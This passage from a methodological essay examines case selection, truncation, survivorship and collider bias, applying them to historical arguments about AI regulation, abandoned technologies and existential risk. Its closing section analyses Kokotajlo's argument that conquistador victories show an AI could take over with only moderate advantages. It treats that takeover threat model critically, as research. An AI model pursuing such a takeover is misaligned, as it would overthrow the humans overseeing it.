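Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found that the improvement had not lasted. Hyperinflation followed from 1973 to 1976. A more likely explanation for the two good years is the strict stabilisation programme that a conservative president, elected in 1958 with 31% of the vote, began in mid-1959.

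Hirschman was more careful than this account suggests. Collier and Mahoney point out that Geddes's quotation from him omits a sentence in which he allowed for the opposite result, that "nothing is resolved". They also say that ending a study in an unusual year risks random error rather than bias, because such a year can mislead in either direction. That is true of a single study with an arbitrary end date, but a sudden change at the end of a series gives researchers a good reason to write about it, so published studies probably report more turning points than there are.

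A conclusion should not rest on the last few observations. An easy check is to remove them and see what remains. In Chile's case, the remaining series ends at 33%. The choice of end date also matters in the debate over British wages during the Industrial Revolution. The start date needs the same check.

### How selection flattens a slope

In the labour example, scholars took something that all their cases shared to be a cause. Selecting cases by their outcome can also hide a real cause when the cases differ in X. The next table uses invented figures for 15 accidents, three at each level of severity, and scores the strictness of the rules that followed each one. The last two columns include only the accidents that led to rules scoring at least 50.

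| Severity (X) | Strictness of rules (Y), all accidents | Average | Scores of 50 or more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 30, 50, 70 | 50 | 50, 70 | 60 |
| 4 | 40, 60, 80 | 60 | 60, 80 | 70 |
| 5 | 50, 70, 90 | 70 | 50, 70, 90 | 70 |

A line fitted to all 15 accidents rises by 10 points for each step in severity. A line fitted to the nine that remain rises by only 4.8, and r² falls from 0.43 to 0.23. This happens because a minor accident stays in the sample only if something else, such as an approaching election, made the rules unusually strict, while severe accidents stay in regardless. Statisticians call this kind of selection truncation. In an example from Collier and Mahoney, keeping only the cases that score at least 120 on a 200-point scale reduces the slope from 0.77 to 0.18.

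Choosing cases by X does not have this effect if the relationship between X and Y is a straight line. Someone who studied only accidents of severity 3 or more would find average scores of 50, 60 and 70, and the correct slope of 10. Collier and Mahoney therefore suggest that people who are mainly interested in high values of Y should choose cases with high values of a suspected cause. To study strict regulation, they would start from severe accidents, including those that did not lead to it.

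A researcher who only cares about the strictest responses still needs the other cases. The accident of severity 5 scored 90, which is 40 points more than the accident of severity 1. The slope from all the cases accounts for the whole difference, but the flattened slope from the smaller sample accounts for only 19 points, so a researcher using that sample would look for special circumstances to explain the other 21. Collier and Mahoney think case-study researchers are prone to this mistake because they are good at finding special circumstances. Studying each case more closely doesn't correct the problem, because the sample remains unrepresentative.

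One of their examples is Michael Porter's book on industrial competitiveness, which compared successful and failing industries, but only within ten countries that were strong competitors overall or quickly becoming so. This design would tend to miss anything that makes a whole economy competitive. Porter concluded that the issues facing each nation are unique. That may be true, but a sample like this would suggest it even if it were false.

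Collier and Mahoney's best objection to Geddes's labour example also rests on truncation. Keeping only cases with high values of Y should weaken a correlation, yet repression and growth were more closely related in fast-growing East Asia than in developing countries generally, so something other than truncation must explain the difference. Repression may have worked differently in East Asia, or the pattern among the seven countries there may be a coincidence.

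### What outcome-selected cases are good for

The methodologists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba wrote that researchers can learn nothing about an outcome's causes from studies in which the outcome never varies, and advised them to avoid such studies. Collier and Mahoney consider this too strong. They also note that the lack of variation is a separate problem from the flattened slope, and that it affects the suspected cause as well as the outcome. For example, someone who studies only countries with light regulation can't tell which of their shared features result from the light regulation.

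Whether a study selects on the outcome depends on what it is meant to explain. Alexander George and Richard Smoke wrote a book about occasions when American deterrence failed, mainly to find out why some failures took the form of a sudden attack and others of a limited probe or gradual pressure. Their cases differed in that respect. Critics complained that the book hardly mentioned deterrence's successes, but the complaint is fair only where George and Smoke treated the same cases as a test of deterrence theory in general.

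Cases that share an outcome have three accepted uses, and the first is to find hypotheses. Geddes calls such cases "ideal for digging into the details" of how something comes about, although researchers must then test the resulting ideas on other cases. When an outcome is poorly understood, it can even be better to start with one or two instances than with a broad comparison, because a researcher who barely knows the subject may measure the wrong things.

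Cases chosen because the outcome occurred can also test a claim that X is necessary for Y. Mahoney and Goertz observe that qualitative researchers often think of causes as necessary or sufficient conditions, which helps explain why they concentrate on such cases. The claim that governments restrict a technology only after a disaster fails this test, because in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the gene-splicing research it funded, before any accident. The revolutions in Mexico and Nicaragua don't refute the claim that revolution requires a foreign threat. Neither followed a military defeat, which was how Geddes measured foreign threat, but both countries could have faced lesser threats.

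Finding X in every case of Y studied is weaker evidence that X is necessary for Y than it seems. If X was present in all of ten randomly chosen cases of Y, it could still be absent from as many as 26% of such cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. A necessary condition may also be trivial. Every revolution has taken place in a country with roads, but almost all countries without revolutions have had roads too.

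The third use is to trace a mechanism, such as how Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret failed. That case doesn't show whether the same pressures existed in fields where scientists did keep a secret.

According to Seawright, other scholars have disputed the early criticisms of choosing cases by their outcome, made by Geddes and by King, Keohane and Verba, and specialists in qualitative methods now give those criticisms little attention. The disputes are mostly about the re-tests of earlier studies and the blanket ban on choosing cases this way, not about the point that studying only cases with the outcome leaves out half of the information.

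### Whether technological disasters produce regulation

The computer scientist Stuart Russell reports in Madhyamam's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation* that some AI executives believe a Chernobyl-scale disaster might be the best case, because it could finally push governments to regulate. *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that a single large AI disaster could stall innovation, much as the public backlash after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed nuclear power. Both arguments assume that technological disasters produce a strong political reaction, and both rely on accidents that are famous partly because of the reaction to them.

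A longer list has the same weakness. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists twelve cases from the history of other technologies, with the harm each caused and the policy that followed. Some change in policy followed ten of them. The exceptions are extreme weather, whose effect on climate policy is unclear, and the possible escape of COVID-19 from a laboratory, which led to no significant change in the rules for virus research.

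Ten out of twelve is not an estimate of how often disasters lead to regulation, because AI Impacts was collecting events that activists had used to promote policies, and its general description of these events already includes the lasting policies that followed. The ten also amount to only eight separate successes. The Tuskegee and Willowbrook medical scandals contributed to the same American law on research ethics, and mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep both preceded the same European moratorium on genetically modified organisms.

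On this list, the amount of harm seems to have little to do with the response. Dolly harmed nobody and Three Mile Island did too little harm to measure, while COVID-19 killed millions. Truncation would produce this pattern even if severity did affect the response, because a harmless event gets onto such a list only when the reaction to it is unusually strong.

The cases left out are harmful events that led to few new rules. The Morris worm of 1988 led to an emergency response team, but not to security requirements for software. Many virologists trace the influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 to a laboratory or a vaccine trial, but it led to no new international rules for laboratories. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, the US Senate rejected wider background checks for gun buyers, although some states tightened their laws. After hackers took the records of about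 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax in 2017, Congress made credit freezes free but passed no general law on data security.

These four cases were also chosen for their outcome, here a weak response. Sceptics use COVID-19 in the same way. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, for example, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on how many Americans came out of the pandemic opposed to vaccines. Such examples refute the claim that disasters always produce regulation, but they can't show how often disasters produce it.

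To estimate how often disasters lead to regulation, a researcher would have to start from the disasters. They could list every accident since 1950 in which a technology killed at least 100 people in a chosen group of countries, and record whether binding rules followed within five years. They would also have to include periods without an accident, as in Sekhon's table, because regulation is sometimes already on the way. The United States founded its Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident, and companies had already cancelled many planned reactors before the accident happened. The five-year limit matters too, because Japan shut down all its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and later reopened some.

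The researcher would also have to decide which rules count. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts a warning shot as successful only if effective action follows, a stricter test than whether any law passed. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a disaster clear enough to serve as a warning would almost have to come from an AI much less capable than a superintelligence, so governments might respond without doing anything about superintelligence. Mad cow disease is a precedent for this kind of misdirected response. It turned Europeans against genetically modified food, although it had spread through cattle feed made from meat and bone. AI Impacts rates both mad cow disease and Dolly as having low relevance to the risks activists were campaigning about. Neither would count as a success under the stricter test, which would cut the ten entries to eight before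 any missing disasters were added.

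## Cases missing from the historical record

A writer who uses every case on a list avoids cherry-picking, but the list itself may be incomplete. Countries disappear, inventors abandon projects and governments lock away files. If cases dropped out for reasons related to the causal factor or the outcome, the remaining ones are misleading. This is survivorship bias, and it is hard to notice because it doesn't come from a mistake by the writer.

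### Countries that owe their existence to oil

Many political scientists believe that oil wealth keeps dictators in power. Hossein Mahdavy suggested why in a 1970 essay on Iran. A government funded by payments from foreign oil companies doesn't have to tax its citizens, so it can ignore, bribe or repress them. Later researchers tested the idea on datasets of all countries. Some people now expect AI to free governments from depending on their citizens in the same way.

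Waldner and Smith (2021), in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, object that a dataset of all countries is already a selected sample. On the eastern shore of the Arabian Peninsula, several small principalities became sovereign states partly because they had oil. Britain had also protected a group of small sultanates around Aden, in the south, but these had no known oil and became part of South Yemen in 1967. A list of today's countries therefore includes Qatar but not the sultanate of Lahej.

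Waldner and Smith analyse the problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. A simplified version looks like this:

oil → sovereignty ← small principality → autocracy

Oil made sovereignty more likely, and being a small principality made it less likely. Small principalities also tended to be autocracies, because a ruling family already held power. The graph has no arrow from oil to autocracy.

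Sovereignty is a collider, a variable that two others both affect. Oil and small size may be unrelated across all territories, but they are related among those that became sovereign. A small principality that became a country probably had oil, since it would have had little chance without it. Among existing countries, oil therefore goes together with ruling families, and so with autocracy.

The table uses invented figures to show the size of the effect. There are 100 territories with oil and 100 without, and 40 in each group are small principalities. All the principalities and half of the larger territories in each group are autocracies. Every territory becomes a country except 36 of the 40 principalities that lack oil.

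| | Autocracies among all territories | Autocracies among territories that became countries |
|---|---|---|
| With oil | 70 of 100 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Without oil | 70 of 100 (70%) | 34 of 64 (53%) |

Oil has no effect on autocracy in this example, but among existing countries it seems to raise the rate of autocracy by 17 percentage points. The gap disappears when principalities are compared only with principalities and larger countries only with larger countries, because all the principalities and half of the larger countries are autocracies, whether or not they have oil.

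When Waldner and Smith corrected for this bias in the real data, the estimated effect of oil on the survival of autocracies became negligible. Their account of how sovereignty arose fits the Arabian Peninsula but not other regions, so the whole correction depends on a handful of states. Their book, *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, gives other reasons to doubt a worldwide effect. It reports that since the early 1980s Latin America's oil producers have become democratic, those of the Middle East have stayed autocratic, and results in Africa and Southeast Asia have been mixed. Smith and Waldner acknowledge that most published research still finds that oil harms democracy.

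*Colonial origins of the resource curse* interprets a similar history differently. In Brunei, oil and indirect colonial rule helped to create a separate state, and the way that state formed contributed to its long autocracy. The study treats this as a newly discovered way that oil causes autocracy, whereas Waldner and Smith would see a bias. The right view depends on whether the question is why the world contains rich oil autocracies, in which case Brunei should count, or what oil would do to a country that already exists, in which case it should be discounted. Predictions about AI and governments are usually of the second kind.

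Colliders also affect comparisons between companies. Suppose caution slows young AI companies down, and the cautious ones survive only if they have rich backers. A researcher who surveyed the survivors would find that cautious companies are unusually well funded, and might wrongly conclude that caution attracts investment. Schneider (2020), in *Collider bias in economic history research*, says that economic historians have tended to handle biases like these one at a time, with some confusion about where they come from. The paper uses causal graphs to treat them together.

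### Technologies that nobody built

In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligent machines, because they had so much to gain. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that much of the disagreement about AI's future comes from beliefs like this about how technology develops, and that technical knowledge of AI can't settle whether those beliefs are true. We mostly remember the technologies that people built, which may make history seem to support Vinge.

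In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas lists technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many contemporaries had thought them inevitable. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas has also compiled a longer list of about 160 candidates, many of which still need investigation.

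Maas thinks even a survey like this may undercount the cases. A cancelled project may leave no public documents, and when a technology doesn't exist, people have little reason to look for the decision that stopped it. If they do come across the project, they may assume it would never have worked.

Missing records can greatly distort estimates of how often people abandon dangerous technologies. Suppose a writer finds 40 such technologies, of which people built 36 and abandoned four. The rate of restraint appears to be 10%. If only a quarter of abandoned technologies leave a record that the writer could find, people actually abandoned about 16, and the rate is 16 out of 52, or 31%.

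Secrecy can produce the opposite error, making a technology seem abandoned when it is still under development. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a very large secret programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992. If one of the four was really a secret programme, the estimate falls to 12 out of 49, or 24%.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects a narrower set of cases, in which someone could have expected to profit from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing. Because they look only for cases of restraint, the collection can show that people sometimes hold back when a lot is at stake, but not how often. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value lost by not pursuing geoengineering,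 the deliberate cooling of the planet, at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

It is less clear that anyone had much incentive to pursue these technologies. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. Most of the benefits of cooling the planet would go to people other than those who paid for it. A drug company that had tested its COVID-19 vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers might have saved many thousands of lives without earning much more. The possibility principle applies here too, so an unbuilt technology is a case of restraint only if somebody had both the means and a reason to build it.

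Missing records can also distort our picture of why people abandon projects. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, discuss an earlier study of 40 AI systems whose owners publicly abandoned them, mostly after release and because of actual or feared harm. To learn about projects that ended at an earlier stage, they combined cases from a database of AI incidents with a survey of practitioners. They sorted the reasons for stopping into six groups: ethical concerns, feedback from people affected, technical problems in development, changes within the organisation, lack of resources, and legal concerns. Many of the decisions had little to do with ethics. The news covers campaigns against harmful systems but usually not teams that give up because they can't get enough data, so someone who relied on it would probably overestimate how often public pressure stops AI projects.

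### What historians and governments leave out

Even with a complete list of cases, a writer has to decide which account of each case to believe. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, points out that social scientists usually take their facts from historians' books, and that historians disagree. Social scientists tend to be most convinced by the accounts that fit the theory they are testing, so they can select evidence without noticing.

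One of Maas's examples shows how much this can matter. He includes a 250-year ban on firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, a story that Noel Perrin made popular in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Other historians describe a country at peace, where the government regulated guns and farmers kept many of them to protect their crops. If they are right, armies mostly stopped needing guns, and Japan is a less remarkable case of a state giving up a powerful weapon than Perrin's account suggests.

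Choosing among historians can make a weak theory look strong. Suppose 30% of historians' accounts support a theory, and a writer tests it on four cases. If the writer picks one account of each case at random, the chance that all four support the theory is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If the writer reads five independent accounts of each case and uses the most favourable, the chance rises to 48%. Lustick proposes studying the pattern of agreement and disagreement among historians instead of treating any one account as the facts.

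Historians also depend on what other people wrote down and kept. Cirone and Spirling, in *Turning History into Data*, note that authors choose what to record, governments choose what to publish, and elites choose what to preserve. They argue that researchers look where the records are best without realizing they are doing so.

Secrecy can bias the historical record in either direction, and the direction is often hard to guess. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, but the public didn't learn of it until the 1990s. A list of nuclear near-accidents compiled in 1985 would therefore have made the danger look smaller than it was. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and told the world only in 1993, so a 1992 list of states that had given up nuclear weapons would have made disarmament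 look too rare.

### Catastrophes that would leave nobody to record them

Humanity's survival so far is some evidence that the risk of catastrophe is low. Suppose a catastrophe has the same independent chance of happening every year. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance of a century without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the chance is about 0.90. Such a century is about 2.5 times as likely under the lower risk, so someone who started out thinking the two risks equally plausible should now be about 71% confident in the lower one.

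*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this kind of evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody could look back on a century in which humanity died out. Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption, which their inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving. About 500 planets will have no eruption, and about 50 will have one and still be inhabited. Only one in 11 of these 550 inhabited planets has an eruption in its past, so inhabitants who took that as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

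The gap grows as the eruptions become deadlier. If nobody ever survives one, every inhabited planet has a past without eruptions, however likely eruptions are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical records should give us no confidence in estimates of how often such events happen. In an earlier version of the argument, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, Ćirković (2007) explains that a future catastrophe could end humanity, but we can't find traces of a past one that did.

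Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the argument considers the quiet record but leaves out the fact that people are still here to read it, which is itself more likely if the risk is low. The next table separates these two pieces of evidence for the quiet century. Each figure shows how strongly the evidence favours a yearly risk of 0.1% over one of 1%.

| Chance that humanity survives a catastrophe | Evidence from people still being here | Further evidence from the quiet record | Combined |
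|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| 50% | 1.57 | 1.57 | 2.47 |
| 10% | 2.26 | 1.10 | 2.47 |
| 0% | 2.47 | 1.00 | 2.47 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right that the deadlier a type of catastrophe is, the less evidence its absence from the historical record provides about its risk. But human survival then provides more evidence, so the total stays the same. Thomas calls overlooking the evidence from survival a form of base-rate neglect, like judging a medical test result without considering how common the disease is.

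Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill learns that Earth has had no fatal eruption and reasonably concludes that fatal eruptions are rare there. Jack lives on Earth and knows the same history. He could never have observed a fatal eruption in Earth's past, but Thomas sees no reason why Jack should therefore conclude anything different.

The comparison with ordinary survivorship bias can mislead for a similar reason. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing from the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack. She would learn a good deal if she picked ten young people on that diet at random and later found that they had all reached 100. Neither study is exactly like our situation, but on Thomas's analysis our survival is informative, as the participants' survival is in the second study.

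Thomas's reply seems right for this simple model, but it depends on the disputed assumption that we should match our confidence to the known chances even when the number of people who exist depends on the result. Some philosophers start instead by imagining that you know you exist but not who you are. Learning that you are one particular person then favours a world of ten people over a world of 100 by ten to one, and this sort of reasoning can change the answer. *How to Select Observers* (2020) likewise finds that these effects can appear or vanish depending on how we suppose observers are selected, and recommends that both sides state their assumptions. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) accepts that the bias exists and thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of ten to 100, which would still leave at least millions of years.

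Most historical arguments about AI don't depend on this dispute. Ćirković and colleagues apply their argument to hazards that could have wiped out our species or its ancestors, and whose frequency we estimate mainly from records on Earth. Financial crises, reactor accidents and broken treaties leave plenty of people to record them, and even a nuclear war in 1962 would probably have left some. A simpler objection applies to arguments that infer the safety of AI from humanity's survival so far. They assume that the yearly risk stays the same, but advanced AI could change it.

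### How to check for missing cases

A researcher can check for countries or companies that disappeared by starting the list at a date before the causal factor could have affected which ones survived. For oil, the list would be the territories of Arabia in 1900 rather than today's members of the United Nations. For AI companies, it could be every company that raised money in 2016, including those that later closed. If no such list exists, the researcher can remove the cases that probably owe their survival to the causal factor and see whether the result holds. In the invented oil example, removing all the small principalities leaves the same rate of autocracy, 50%, among countries with oil and countries without it.

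For technologies, it helps to start from proposals instead of products. Old budget requests, patent applications and lists of military projects name many things that nobody built, and a researcher can trace what happened to each one. It also helps to calculate how many missing cases would overturn the conclusion. With 36 technologies built and four abandoned, 32 unrecorded abandonments would make restraint as common as building. A reader can then judge whether that many are likely to exist.

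A researcher can check for historians' selection by reading at least two accounts of each important case, including one by a critic of the first, then classifying the case separately under each account and reporting how many classifications change. For subjects that governments keep secret, the researcher can compare lists of cases made before and after the archives opened. If a third of the American cases changed when the American archives opened, the Soviet cases whose files are still closed deserve less trust.

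The problem of observer survival hardly arises for catastrophes that would have left people to write the history. For those that would have left no one, it helps to look for evidence that doesn't depend on our survival. Ćirković and colleagues suggest craters on the Moon and exploding stars in other galaxies, although they warn that lunar craters are hard to date. It also helps to calculate the risk both with and without a correction for observer survival. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, for example, estimated how often a physical catastrophe might destroy every planet in a region of space. With their correction, the average interval between such events was at least 2.5 billion years, at 95% confidence. Thomas recalculated it without the correction and got at least 4.5 billion. Either figure makes the yearly risk tiny, so people can use the estimate without settling the philosophical dispute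 about the correction.

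## Typical, extreme and deviant cases

A list of comparable cases may be too long to study in full, so a writer usually has to choose a few. Choosing at random would keep writers from picking the cases they like, but it works badly for small samples. In the computer experiment by Seawright and Gerring described earlier, roughly four in ten random samples of five cases would miss the true average of 0.5 by more than 0.1. The standard deviation of the sample averages shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.05 would take about 33 cases.

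A small random sample can also miss what one wants to study. If one technology in ten caused a disaster, a random sample of five would include no disasters 59% of the time.

The alternative is to choose each case for its position among the others. This requires at least a rough idea of where the other cases stand on X and Y. Arguments about AI rarely include scores for X and Y, but anyone who has listed the cases can usually mark each one as high, middling or low on each variable.

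### Eight invented invasions

The table describes eight imaginary invasions. X is the invader's technological lead on a scale from 0 to 10, and Y is the percentage of the target's territory that the invader held ten years later. The predictions come from the straight line that best fits all eight invasions, Y = 20 + 4X.

| Invasion | Lead (X) | Territory held (Y) | Predicted Y | Gap | Cook's distance |
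|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 36 | 24 | +12 | 0.40 |
| B | 2 | 16 | 28 | −12 | 0.19 |
| C | 4 | 25 | 36 | −11 | 0.06 |
| D | 5 | 35 | 40 | −5 | 0.01 |
| E | 5 | 66 | 40 | +26 | 0.26 |
| F | 6 | 32 | 44 | −12 | 0.07 |
| G | 7 | 47 | 48 | −1 | 0.00 |
| H | 10 | 63 | 60 | +3 | 0.07 |

Three of the selection rules have simple formulas, in which the vertical bars mean that one ignores the sign:

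- typicality = −|Y − predicted Y|
- extremeness = |X − average X| / standard deviation of X, or the same with Y in place of X
- deviance = |Y − predicted Y|

The most typical invasion is G, whose outcome was one point away from the prediction. H is the most extreme on X, because its lead is 1.77 standard deviations above the average of 5. E is the most extreme on Y, at 1.48 standard deviations above the average of 40, and also the most deviant. But extreme and deviant cases are often different. H held almost as much territory as E, but that was expected given its large lead, so H is not deviant.

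An influential case is one that the general pattern depends on. Cook's distance measures this by removing a case, fitting the line again and seeing how far the predictions move. It adds up the squared changes in all the predictions and divides by twice the variance of the gaps. A has the highest score. Removing A would raise the extra territory predicted for each extra point of lead from 4 points to 5.5. Removing E would leave that figure at exactly 4, because E's lead is average and E only raises the whole line.

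Diverse cases together cover the range of the population. A researcher can find them by splitting the invasions by whether the lead is above 5.5 and whether the territory held is above 40%, which makes four groups: A to D, E alone, F alone, and G with H. The researcher then takes one invasion from each group, drawing at random where a group has more than one.

### What each choice is good for

*Typical cases* help to explain how a pattern comes about. A researcher could search G's records for the steps by which better weapons led to captured towns. Studying G alone can't show that the pattern exists, because G counts as typical only by comparison with the other seven invasions. There may be many typical cases to choose from. When Seawright and Gerring used countries' wealth to predict their democracy scores in 1995, 26 countries came within a point of the prediction on a 21-point scale. The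 most common mistake is to call a case typical because it is familiar. Someone who offers the smartphone as a typical new technology should be able to state the pattern it fits and name some technologies that don't fit it.

*Extreme cases* are for exploring a subject that nobody understands well yet, because a cause or an outcome is easier to notice when there is a lot of it. In the democracy data, the most extreme countries were Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which both had the lowest possible score. Seawright and Gerring defend choosing extreme cases against the charge of selecting on the outcome, as long as the researcher keeps comparing the extreme case with the rest of the population. People misuse extreme cases when they treat them as forecasts. Chernobyl shows how bad a reactor accident can be, but it is a poor guide to the next accident with any technology.

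*Deviant cases* can reveal a missing cause. The eight countries furthest from their predictions, among them Cuba, Iran and Singapore, were all less democratic than their wealth predicted, which suggests the model left something out. A researcher with an explanation for a deviant case can then add the new factor to the general model and see whether it improves the predictions for other cases. If a civil war explains how E's invader did so well, civil wars should have helped other invaders too. Many writers skip that step and explain each exception by its own special circumstances. A deviant case can also refute a claim that allows no exceptions, but it can't refute a claim that something is merely likely, though people often use one that way.

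*Influential cases* are worth studying to check that they belong in the population and have been scored correctly. Nepal had by far the most influence in the democracy data. The usual warning sign is a Cook's distance of 1 or more, according to Seawright's teaching slides, *Case Selection* (2025), so A would not cause much alarm. A single case can sway the result most in a short list, and most lists in debates about AI are short. A conclusion about arms control, for example, may change completely when nuclear weapons are taken out. But large influence alone is not a reason to drop a case, and dropping one because it spoils the result is another form of cherry-picking.

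Seawright and Gerring judge that *diverse cases* probably have the best claim to represent the population because they include its whole range, but these cases don't preserve its proportions. Two of the four invasions in the diverse sample would have held more than 40% of the territory, compared with three of the eight in the table, and the distortion can be much larger. A writer who describes one triumphant technology and one disastrous one covers the range, but readers may think the two results are equally common.

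Seawright and Gerring's list also includes most similar and most different cases, which researchers choose in pairs or larger sets for comparison.

### Which rules work best

Methodologists have tested these rules on simulated data and reached different conclusions, mainly because they wanted the cases for different purposes.

Herron and Quinn (2016), in *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods*, compared nine methods of choosing cases to estimate the size of a causal effect. Random sampling, influential cases and diverse cases generally did best. For a scholar who can study only one or two cases, the simple rule of dividing the population into four groups by whether X and Y are present or absent, then drawing from the largest group, did about as well as the complicated methods. In the invasion table, that would mean drawing from A to D, the small leads that won little territory,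 which writers are least likely to pick. Herron and Quinn think scholars should abandon several common methods that work only in unusual situations.

Their support for random sampling is compatible with Seawright and Gerring's objection to it. Five random cases give a noisy estimate, but so do five deliberately chosen ones, and the rule for choosing them may also bias the estimate.

The simulations also make historical research look easier than it is. Herron and Quinn gave their imaginary scholar a population of 10,000 cases, as the political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs explain in *Case Selection*, a textbook chapter. They also assumed that studying a case reveals for certain whether X made the difference in it. Real cases can be much harder to settle. Historians have argued for centuries about what made the difference in the Spanish conquest of Mexico.

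Seawright (2016), in *The Case for Selecting Cases That Are Deviant or Extreme on the Independent Variable*, asked which methods are best for discovery, meaning finding things that the existing statistics have missed. Deviant cases and cases extreme on X came out ahead for a wide range of such goals. Typical cases, cases extreme on Y and most similar cases were much less useful than scholars had assumed. The 2025 slides break the ratings down by goal:

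| What the researcher hopes to find | Deviant | Influential | Extreme on X | Extreme on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in measuring Y | Good | Mixed | Poor | Good |
| Errors in measuring X | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Poor |
| A hidden cause of both X and Y | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Good |
| The steps that link X to Y | Good | Mixed | Good | Mixed |

Cases extreme on Y do better here than the 2016 summary suggests. They are also by far the most common kind in arguments about AI, where people cite the worst accident or the fastest takeoff. Cases extreme on X are much rarer. Seawright would advise someone who wants to know how secrecy affects a dangerous technology to study the most secretive project, whatever happened to it.

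A case can be close to the line by accident, as Hertog (2021) points out in *Taking Causal Heterogeneity Seriously*. This is a problem for the usual advice that such typical cases are the best place to see how X leads to Y. The effect of X may vary from case to case, and other influences also affect the outcome. If X has an unusually small effect in one case and other influences make up the difference, the case still looks typical. According to the line, the invader's technology accounts for 28 of the 47 points of territory in G. Perhaps technology really contributed only ten, and a famine in the target country accounted for most of the rest. A historian who studied G as a typical case would then wrongly conclude that technology hardly matters in general.

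To see how often this happens, Hertog simulated 10,000 cases in which the two kinds of variation were equally large. The variation wiped out almost half or more of the effect that X has at its strongest in 12.7% of cases just below the line, but in only 1.6% of cases moderately above it. The exact figures depend on his assumptions, and nobody can observe the true mixture of the two kinds of variation in real data.

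His advice depends on whether the researcher already has a mechanism in mind. To test one, it is better to pick a case with a high X and an outcome somewhat stronger than predicted, because the mechanism should be easy to see there if it exists. If it is missing even in such a case, it is probably missing elsewhere. A researcher who is still looking for a mechanism could be misled by a case like this, because its unusually strong outcome may be due to something peculiar to that case. If there is time for only one case, that researcher is safer choosing one near the line. The best option is to compare two cases from opposite ends of X whose outcomes differ by more than the line predicts, such as B and H in the table. In Hertog's simulations, random variation never erased the whole difference between two cases chosen this way.

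Humphreys and Jacobs doubt that any general rule for choosing cases will work. In one of their examples, a researcher learns most from cases where X and Y both occurred and nothing from cases without X. Under different assumptions about how the world works, the most useful cases are those where neither occurred. They recommend that, before choosing, researchers write down what they might find in each candidate case and how each possible finding would change the answer. A case isn't worth studying if no possible finding would change the answer.

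Many scholars follow none of this advice. Kendra Koivu and Annika Hinze, in *Cases of Convenience?* (2017), present evidence that political scientists often choose cases because they are convenient. Seawright and Gerring accept time, money, expertise and access as legitimate reasons, but want researchers to work out afterwards how the chosen cases compare with the rest. Most people who argue about AI draw on the history they happen to know, and they can make the same comparison.

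### The conquistadors as precedents for AI takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay on the conquistadors, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), is a good test of these distinctions because it relies openly on extreme cases and he has answered critics in detail. Kokotajlo argues that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world quickly with only moderately better technology and strategy. An AI might therefore take over without the overwhelming inventions that many people imagine it would need.

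Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and brought down an empire of several million people in two years. Francisco Pizarro reached the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor in an ambush. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually commanded about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

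In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo explains that he was arguing against a "simple model" of conquest. Under this model, an AI that starts in a laboratory with few resources would need a godlike advantage to take over, because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo calls Cortés and Pizarro "probably the most extreme examples" against it. They are extreme on Y, but the argument depends on their being deviant. Like the invader in invasion E, they won far more than their lead predicted. If they had arrived with machine guns, their victories would have been just as extreme but would have fit the simple model.

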